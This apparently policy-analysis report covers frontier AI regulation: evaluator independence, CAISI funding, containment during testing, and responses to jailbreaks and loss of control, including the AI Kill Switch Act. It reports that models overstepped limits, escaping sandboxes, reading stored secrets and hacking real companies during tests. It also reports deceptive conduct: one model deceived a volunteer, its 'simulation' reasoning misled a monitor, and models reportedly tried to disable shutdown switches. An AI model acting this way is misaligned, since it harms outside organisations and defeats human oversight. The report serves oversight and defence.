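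Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. This is probably the best remedy, because developers could no longer choose their evaluators. A shared fund would also stop evaluators from depending on one developer's fees. The October bill reportedly lets developers pay evaluators directly as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but an evaluator may still go easy on a developer to keep its business.

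Ball relies on a shared penalty. If a certifier proves negligent, the government can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified then loses its protection from lawsuits. This gives careful companies a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But the penalty may be too severe to use. If one certifier covered most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose nearly every large developer to lawsuits at once, so officials would have a strong reason to overlook its mistakes.

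The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, and requires it to revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods become obsolete. But the developer still hires the verifier, and the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim can prove that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The threat of losing a licence must therefore be the main incentive for verifiers to be rigorous.

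### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

American law lets the FAA delegate approval of parts of an aircraft's design to the manufacturer's own employees, because the agency has too few engineers to check everything. The 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down on a signal from one sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, after the FAA had seen a weaker version. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

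The House Transportation Committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator to respond to the software's fault. Official guidance assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds. Several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew of the result, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

All the AI proposals improve on this arrangement by using examiners from outside the company. But outside examiners can also become dependent on the companies they examine. The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending thresholds would cover only a handful of developers, so a verifier might have just one or two clients and could go out of business if it lost one. Commerce would need its own experts to recognise a weak report, just as the FAA needed engineers who could question Boeing's engineers.

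The simulator result was also in the company's internal records, so a tester given only the finished aircraft would not have found it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. Without such access, even a completely independent certifier could repeat the FAA's mistake.

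### Can a government use the power fairly?

Sexton treats the Fable shutdown as a warning about political favouritism. The officials who heard about the jailbreak had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations, and Sexton asks whether a similar call about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have led to the same order. Customers had no way to tell whether the officials had acted in good faith.

Secrecy makes such suspicions hard to disprove. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* points out that regulators do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars. It also suggests that the government has little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify that a model is safe.

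A government can abuse a blocking power by stopping a critic's model or by leaving an ally's dangerous model alone. Courts are much better at preventing the first abuse. Under the FRONTIER Act, Harrow could eventually ask a judge to cancel an unfair order, but the bill gives nobody a clear way to make the Secretary issue an order. The Secretary must consult the department's under secretary for AI security, but can overrule that official. Publicity is the best protection against favouritism towards an ally, and the bill requires developers to publish their verifiers' reports within 30 days, although they can redact trade secrets and sensitive details.

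The bill requires less disclosure for provisional orders. The Secretary would have to send them to Congress but would not have to publish them, so a model could be unavailable for 45 days with no official public explanation. The lack of early court review may also be unconstitutional under *Freedman v. Maryland* if judges treat a model's answers as speech.

Anthropic's framework suggests a better balance for emergencies, in which an agency could impose a temporary restriction at once, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. A limit of about two weeks would require officials to show a judge their evidence soon after they stop a dangerous model. A judge can examine classified evidence in private.

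Private certifiers offer only partial protection from the White House, because officials would still grant and revoke their licences. Ball would give this power to a commission with some members appointed by Congress and others by the president. That is safer than giving it to one political appointee, though a commission is usually slower.

### Does CAISI have enough money?

CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers too small to assess frontier models reliably and systematically. Adding 50 long software tasks to a single test could cost more than $1 million. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorised $100 million a year for 2027–2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also have written CAISI into law. Congress has not yet done this, so a Commerce Secretary can reorganise CAISI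 without asking Congress, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025 when he renamed it from the AI Safety Institute.

An authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money later. Ball cites a discouraging precedent from the same department, where the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips was short of money and used outdated computer systems even though both parties supported the controls.

The shortage matters most under OpenAI's framework, because developers can release their models when CAISI runs late. Suppose CAISI has three teams, and each needs the full 30 days the law allows to evaluate a model. They could evaluate about 36 models a year, but if five developers submitted models in the same week, two would reach the deadline before a team had started on them. Developers that watch each other's launches often release models close together, and one that wanted to avoid scrutiny could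 choose a busy week. Congress could also make the compulsory evaluation meaningless by not funding it.

OpenAI proposes to strengthen CAISI first, with faster hiring, competitive pay, access to classified computers and temporary posts for industry experts. It would make evaluation compulsory only when CAISI was ready. Waiting avoids a false promise of safety, but if Congress never funds CAISI properly, the programme never has to start.

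Industry money could solve the problem if developers had no control over it. American drug companies have paid the FDA fees for its reviews since 1992, whether or not the agency approves their drugs. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registration. Congress could extend the fee to cover testing and let CAISI keep the money without a new vote each year. An agency that depends on fees can still become too eager to please the companies that pay them, but a company cannot take its fee to a more lenient agency.

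### Would approval protect the largest companies?

Critics of approval argue that it protects established companies and delays useful models. A $10 million certificate would take 0.1% of yearly revenue from a developer that earns $10 billion, but 10% from one that earns $100 million. Large developers can also hire former officials and learn what the testers expect. Hassabis predicts that the "Frontier Lab" designation would carry prestige, which could draw customers away from smaller competitors.

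Delay can also harm the public. Sexton, who supports compulsory review, acknowledges that agencies can take years and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. A delayed model might have helped hospitals fix their software before criminals attacked it. The proposals contain three main ways to reduce this harm, and each gives up some safety.

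**High thresholds** spare small companies. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, and the FRONTIER Act reserves its strictest duties for the largest developers. But models with slightly older abilities escape review. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that DeepSeek V4 Pro took less than a tenth of the computation that the bill requires for a "frontier model", so even the emergency power would not apply to it. The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, although dangerous abilities require less computation every year. Congress should at least let the department lower them too.

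**Fixed deadlines** let a developer plan its launch, but they limit what testers can find. A 30-day review could not include a trial like the one with 153 novices, whose laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks. A developer could also use up the time by answering questions slowly. The law could pause the deadline whenever the tester is waiting for the developer, and let testers start longer experiments during the model's training.

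**Default release** prevents a slow review from becoming a ban, but the models released unexamined may be the most unusual ones, because they are the most likely to need extra time. As a compromise, the developer could release the model only to vetted customers if the deadline passes, and to everyone 30 days later unless testers have found a specific danger. Sexton would in any case give the defenders of critical infrastructure access first. The developer would still lose some sales, and a vetted customer could leak or misuse the model. But an understaffed agency could delay full release by at most 30 days, and it could use that time to look for dangers it had missed.

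## How can a model be contained during development and testing?

During those 30 extra days, testers would work with a model that might be able to attack a power grid. Its filters would probably be off so that the testers could see its full ability. The developer and the testers therefore have to isolate the model from real systems and protect it from theft.

### Four layers of protection

Harrow's testers run Tern in a sandbox so that any attack it attempts hits only simulated targets. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a sandbox with no internet access by default, and to check this before every evaluation. It also asks them to first let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, and to make sure that the task has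 a solution, because an agent that cannot finish a task as intended often looks for another way.

Limits on network access and credentials (passwords and access keys) reduce the damage if Tern gets out of the sandbox or an intruder takes over an employee's account. Harrow can block outgoing connections from its computers by default and store credentials where the model cannot reach them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for a security-monitoring tool. They also ran code on 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

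Weight security protects against theft, which would let a thief use Tern without paying to train it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and less than half a cent for producing a thousand tokens with a trained model. The thief may be an outsider, such as a criminal or a foreign intelligence service, or an employee with a legitimate account. Encryption and limits on outgoing data help against both. Harrow also needs background checks and a rule that two people must approve sensitive operations to protect against insiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that internal models can increase the damage a malicious insider does.

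Monitoring can catch what the other layers miss, but it prevents harm only if it can stop the run. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, the company mostly reviewed a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. Training needs the same protection, because in reinforcement learning a model practises in many simulated environments. Anthropic paused the riskier environments for several weeks while it built a similar monitor.

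### How well do developers protect their weights?

RAND's report defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker that each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

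The leading developers are probably near SL3, where the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* places them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used company documents and other sources to describe a typical frontier developer, which limits outgoing data and requires several people to approve access to its most sensitive assets, but does not have the strongest possible security. Neither work is based on an inspection, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had made no public security commitments.

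That review found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly. The lack of known thefts is weak evidence of good security, because a spy agency that copied a model would keep quiet about it. SL3 may also be a generous estimate. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. They reportedly gained use of the model, not its weights, but a developer at SL3 should be able to prevent such abuse of legitimate access.

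Companies' promises are often too vague to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists model weight security as a common element of twelve companies' policies. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for numerical containment thresholds. The developer had promised to make theft "extremely difficult" without saying how anyone would measure that.

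For SL5, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their draft would keep the weights in a closed enclave, inside a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on the enclave's outgoing data would prevent theft over the network even if other defences failed. Suppose that Tern's weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabit per second. Copying them would take

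2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days.

The same connection could carry about 30,000 tokens of text per second, which might be enough for Harrow's researchers but not for a popular public service. The design therefore suits a model that a company keeps for its own research much better than one it sells online.

The group behind the draft wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, so the protection could arrive after the models that most need it. The draft leaves open whether companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. Even SL5 protection for weights would not keep a training method secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can pass on some methods in a brief conversation.

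### The tests that reached real companies

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real organisations' systems while being tested for hacking ability. Except in the Hugging Face case, one firm, Irregular, ran the test environments, which had internet access by mistake.

A Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular told Google in late July, but Google did not disclose the incident until September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it (Rediff, *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'*, 2026). Google argued that the incident did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it recognised the mistake. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). OpenAI also disclosed an incident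 at Irregular, separate from the one in which its models exploited an unknown flaw to escape.

Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, involving six of 141,006 test runs. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

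Checking a sample of runs afterwards is not enough. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1,000 of the 141,006 runs, it would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

### Why did the models continue?

The immediate cause was the open connection. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the instructions stated that the models had no internet access but not which systems were off limits. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company.

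The models' behaviour was also at fault. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers reran it from points in the transcript and made that evidence clearer, it acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it continued much less often. An internal research model stopped after it recognised that its target was real, but in most reruns it kept attacking.

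Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. In July, the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the evaluation supply chain, which explains why several developers had the same accident. But the models would still have been reckless if the sandbox had worked, and Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how reckless they were.

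Newer models do better, but they still often take severely harmful actions. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The models also believed, correctly, that their surroundings were fake.

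Mythos 5's written reasoning would have misled one of Anthropic's monitors too. The monitor, an AI model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning described everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A monitor should therefore also judge actions without seeing the model's reasoning.

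### Evaluators need containment standards too

Testing can also go wrong when testers deliberately give models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which Britain's AI Security Institute gave models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, to measure what a real attacker could do with them. In 10 of 122 runs, models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The institute ended every run within an hour of a security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general network monitoring because nobody had set up a monitor for the test itself.

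Testing a dangerous ability is therefore hazardous, and a law that requires more testing will create more places where an unfiltered model could do harm. Thieves also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own, including the theft in March of an access key for public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

CAISI, private verifiers and the "trusted partners" who receive models early should have to meet containment standards that match their access. If a tester only sends requests to Harrow's servers, it needs a closed sandbox and a live monitor. The agency in *Certified Safe* would receive the weights, so it would need security as good as Harrow's. Otherwise, it would be the easiest place to steal Tern from. Realistic tests sometimes need internet access, and AISI now requires a specific justification for it. CyberScoop reports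 that OpenAI will also review outside testers' requests for access and their rules for stopping a run.

The people best able to write such standards often have a stake in them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, ranked specifications for top-quality security testing second for cost-effectiveness. Three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and the paper discloses that the firm could profit from its recommendations. Irregular's chief executive also co-wrote RAND's report on security levels, according to the firm's *Securing AI Model Weights*. This expertise is valuable, but a government should not let a testing firm write the standard and then certify itself against it.

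### What do laws and proposals require?

Existing laws barely address test environments. European law requires the largest models to be protected against theft, and California's rules on internal use extend to models that get around oversight, but neither specifies a security level. The White House Accord's commitment on unintended hacking applies more directly to the summer's incidents, but it is voluntary.

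Anthropic's June framework is more specific. It would require developers to maintain a security programme that covers the weights, the training systems and partners' access, and to give the agency detailed documents on request. Developers would also have to hire or assign people to attack their defences regularly (penetration testing), and tell the agency what kinds of weakness this revealed and whether they had fixed them. Evaluators and other outsiders with privileged access would need protection in proportion to the harm a breach could cause.

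But the framework's duty to report incidents has a large gap. It covers

- stolen or maliciously altered weights;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

None of the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed clearly fits any of these. A better rule would also cover any unauthorised access to a real outside system, even if the model did no damage. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI argues that voluntary reporting has not been enough, and wants compulsory reporting with the power to investigate.

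Governments could enforce security standards without licensing every model. A RAND study describes a programme that would authorise developers for federal use, and an industry consortium that would certify companies. The federal programme would give developers a commercial reason to improve security, but only if they wanted government customers.

### What could an inspector verify?

An outside inspector could check some of these requirements directly, but others only in part.

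| Requirement | How to check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access from the sandbox | Try to connect from inside before each evaluation | Whether the model can find an unknown flaw |
| Limit on data leaving the weight servers | Inspect the hardware and measure the flow | Whether someone could carry out a physical copy |
| Few people with access, and two-person approval | Compare accounts and logs with staff lists | Whether two employees are working together |
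| Monitor that can stop a run | Stage a breach without warning | Whether it would catch unfamiliar behaviour |
| Resistance to a state's best hackers | Hire experts to attempt a break-in | Whether better attackers would succeed |

A simple connection test would probably have revealed the fault in Irregular's environments, but it would not have revealed the unknown flaw that let OpenAI's models escape. An inspector who checked only for open connections could therefore have approved OpenAI's sandbox. For the most capable models, the inspector should also stage an escape and measure how long the developer takes to notice it and end the run.

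## How can harm be limited once a model is in use?

When a test goes wrong, the developer can stop it. Once Tern has millions of users, switching it off would disrupt the hospitals, shops and software companies that depend on it. Harrow and the governments that regulate it therefore also need milder responses, and a quick way to choose among them.

### Seven responses, from mildest to strongest

The times in this table are rough estimates, except those for identity checks and worldwide withdrawal, which come from actual cases.

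| Response | Who can carry it out | How fast | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for one jailbreak | Developer | Hours to days, or much longer for a deep flaw | Very little |
| Tighter monitoring | Developer or hosting company | Hours to days | Privacy, because the company keeps more of their data |
| Removal of one capability | Developer | Days | Refusals of some harmless requests |
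| Identity checks | Developer | Two days to several weeks per customer | Paperwork, and exclusion for some honest users |
| Staged access | Developer, sometimes with a government | Immediate if planned before release | A wait of weeks or months for most users |
| Suspension in one country | Developer, usually on that country's orders | Days | Loss of the model in that country |
| Worldwide withdrawal | Developer, possibly on its home government's orders | Hours | Loss of the model for everyone |

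A patch usually trains a filter to recognise one jailbreak, but attackers can look for another. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) explains that filters learn from examples to separate safe requests from dangerous ones, and that none does so perfectly. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute developed an automated way to exploit this. It adds random distortions to forbidden requests until some get through, then uses the success rate to improve the attack while gradually removing the distortions. In April, the institute took only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A patch therefore only delays attackers, and monitoring is needed to detect the jailbreaks they find next.

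Harrow can rarely cut a single skill out of Tern's weights, so it usually has to block requests for that skill instead. For Fable 5, Anthropic blocks requests to write attack code or to find flaws that other public models would miss. It also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". A wider margin stops more attackers but frustrates more of the people who defend computer networks.

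Identity checks can restore those people's access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels of access. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, using a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The middle level is for organisations that test defences by attacking them. Its target is two weeks, though heavy demand has slowed reviews. The highest level has no target because Anthropic examines each organisation in depth with the US government. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year, which excludes honest start-ups. Verifying a customer also doesn't help if a criminal later takes over the account.

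A developer can suspend a model in one country by blocking local internet addresses and payment cards. OpenAI did this in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, after the data-protection authority objected to ChatGPT. Determined users can get around such a block by routing their traffic through another country. Blocking by nationality is harder, which is why everyone lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 after an American order about foreigners' access.

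Withdrawing a model worldwide is the fastest of the strong measures, but it also takes the model away from defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity industry after the June shutdown. Harrow could reduce the damage by keeping an older version of Tern ready for customers to switch to.

### Mythos and the defenders' head start

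The best-documented case of staged access began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

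In early June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements. A week later, it released Fable 5, the more restricted version, to everyone.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested whether Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview to advertise it, as sceptics suspected. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), so the jump was real. GPT-5.5, a competitor's model, was about three months ahead of the same trend, which put it only about four months of normal progress behind Mythos Preview.

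Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but these organisations were also searching much harder, with Anthropic paying for much of the computing. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

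A head start of a few months is useful only if defenders can repair software that quickly. Some can, such as Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find in an earlier version. The partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). But volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that others build on, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or 12%. The true share is probably higher, because some reports were recent and Anthropic may not know about every fix. Even so, most of the known flaws were probably still unpatched seven months after the project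 began.

In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can check against the details once they are released. This prevents Anthropic from changing its account of a finding later, but outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the unpublished flaws are.

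Staged access has two other weaknesses. The first is that access can leak to outsiders. Those who reached Mythos Preview through a contractor on its first day guessed its online location, partly from leaked information about Anthropic's habits, and Fortune (2026) reported two weeks later that they still had access. The second is that a private company decides whom to protect first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get in. A bank can lobby much more easily than a rural water utility, so the developer should publish its criteria and reserve places for operators that would otherwise be overlooked.

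### Rasser's 72-hour review

Staged access requires planning, but a jailbreak can appear at any time. Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, proposes a procedure for such emergencies. Congress would create an independent agency, with CAISI as its technical core, to review frontier models for 30 days before release. If someone later reported a credible and acute threat, the agency would already know how the model normally behaves and would act in four steps.

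1. Within 72 hours, it checks whether the specific claim is true. It does not evaluate the whole model again.
2. If the claim holds up, it issues a temporary order that is proportionate to the danger.
3. Independent experts validate the finding.
4. Within 30 days, it publishes or files a written finding that justifies keeping, changing or ending the order.

The government bears the burden of proof throughout. The order lapses if the agency misses a deadline, and the developer can challenge the order in court.

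Suppose Harrow is an American company, and on Monday at 9 a.m. a security firm reports a jailbreak, a prompt that makes Tern write attacks on hospital software. The agency has until Thursday at 9 a.m. to find out how serious it is. CNAS suggests assessing how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it works only for single answers or also when the model acts alone for hours, how dangerous the results are, and how many people can obtain the method.

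The danger depends on what attackers could already do without Tern. A draft severity scale from Anthropic, which runs from 0 to 4, illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would score 0 because every security scanner already detects it. So the agency should give the hospital request to other public models. If they write the same attack without a jailbreak, restricting Tern would achieve little.

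Rasser's proposal matches four levels of danger with four levels of response. For Tern, they might look like this.

| What the agency finds by Thursday | Rasser's response | What Harrow would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt works on one old flaw that other models also exploit | Patch and monitoring | Fix the filter and watch for similar prompts |
| It works on several flaws, but only an expert could use the results | Conditions on use, narrower access and more logging | Allow security work only for verified customers |
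| It gives novices working attacks, but few people know the prompt | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a required fix | Limit Tern to vetted customers until the fix passes a test |
| The prompt is public and criminals are attacking hospitals with it | Emergency order, classified review and involvement of other agencies | Possibly withdraw Tern altogether |

Suppose the agency reaches the third finding. Harrow restricts Tern on Thursday, and outside experts repeat the tests. If they confirm the result, the written finding keeps the restriction in place until Harrow's fix works. If they find that the attacks fail against real hospital systems, the agency should require only a patch. If they haven't finished after 30 days, all customers regain access to Tern.

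The lapse rule could lift the restrictions on a dangerous model just because the experts needed five weeks instead of four. Allowing a single extension, if a judge approves it, would fix this with few drawbacks. The 72 hours are a more serious problem in the fourth case, where even a few hours' delay matters. Harrow should be able to pause Tern within an hour, without waiting for an order.

Rasser responds to the objection that three days is too short mainly by arguing that the agency would be checking one claim against tests it had already done. This is convincing if the agency has enough staff. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations but has only about 30 staff, and Rasser puts its total funding since 2024 at roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

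### How soon must a developer report an incident?

The agency can respond only to problems it learns about. According to Rasser, the government learned of the June jailbreak because Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent desk that receives such reports, reproduces each attack and tries it on other companies' models. That last step matters because the same attack often works on several models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites research by one of its authors that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models.

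Most reporting deadlines are too long for an emergency. Anthropic's framework would give developers 15 days to report a critical incident after they discover it, which is the same as California's normal limit and five times as long as Rasser's whole emergency review. New York's 72-hour limit, or the 24 hours that California allows when people are in imminent danger, would be much more useful. A short first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 15 days would suit both the officials who have to act and the engineers still working out what happened. The law should not punish a developer whose honest first notice turns out to be wrong.

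In late June, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act that would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). A month later, he co-sponsored a bill that goes further.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Moran and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill covers a company that offers an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used a system that would cost more than $100 million to train at current cloud prices.

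The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules that require these companies to be able to

- stop a model from producing answers;
- end all users' access;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", in which a model sabotages a shutdown, hides its actions from monitoring or escapes control, or in which its unintended behaviour kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

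Once such an incident occurs, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any proportionate action, up to a shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records for investigators and warn its users. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and a lack of reply within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

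This power is meant for loss of control and is poorly suited to misuse. A reported jailbreak that had not yet hurt anyone would probably not count as a covered incident, so the bill would not have applied to Fable in June. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, began inside a test with an unreleased model. Unlike Rasser's temporary order, an order under the bill has no expiry date. Congress could fix these three problems by covering credible threats, including incidents in any test that reaches a real outside system, and adding a time limit.

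Critics disagree about who should control a kill switch and whether it would work. Senator John Kennedy wants the companies to control it, not the government. Bill Gates called a kill switch "not enough" and prefers continuous automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Semafor notes that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable such switches. Cutting the power to Harrow's servers would still stop any copy that remained on them. Gates is right that somebody also has to notice the problem, so a kill switch should be combined with monitoring.

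On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a senior Republican, also supports a kill switch. If the bill doesn't pass this session, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its chances may then be better, because Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest post in the House.

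### Copies that nobody can recall

All these measures depend on users reaching Tern through Harrow. If Harrow had published the weights, or a thief had copied them, users could run the model without an account that Harrow could suspend. They could also ignore its patches, remove its filters and train the model to stop refusing.

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models has made the dispute over who may use Mythos irrelevant. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Governments still have three ways to reduce the harm.

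**Hosting rules** would let a government order websites to stop distributing a dangerous model and cloud companies to stop running it for customers. That would stop many casual users within days. Skilled users could still get a copy through file-sharing networks, and a foreign intelligence service that stole the weights would run them in its own data centre.

**Limits on large-scale computing** make it harder to run a big model, or many copies of a small one. A model with 1 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K2, takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter, so it needs 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A criminal group could rent 13 chips without attracting attention, but running thousands of copies at once in an attack would require a large cluster, whose operator could check who was paying. These limits are least effective against small models that run on a single gaming chip.

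**Testing before publication** is the most valuable of the three, because publication can't be undone. The testers should switch off Tern's filters and try to train away its refusals, since anyone who downloads it could do the same. Harrow could also offer Tern as an online service for several months and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turned up. But a government can require this only of developers it has authority over.

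### The case for open release

Open weights also protect users, because no company or government can switch the model off. The customers who lost access to Fable for 18 days could have kept using an open-weight model. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and independent researchers can study its internal workings as well as its answers.

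Open models help defenders too. Epoch AI cites a claim by AISLE, a security start-up, that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than discovering it in millions of lines of code, but a volunteer not invited to join Glasswing could still use such a model to check a program. Rasser argues that sudden American restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper than American ones and nearly as capable.

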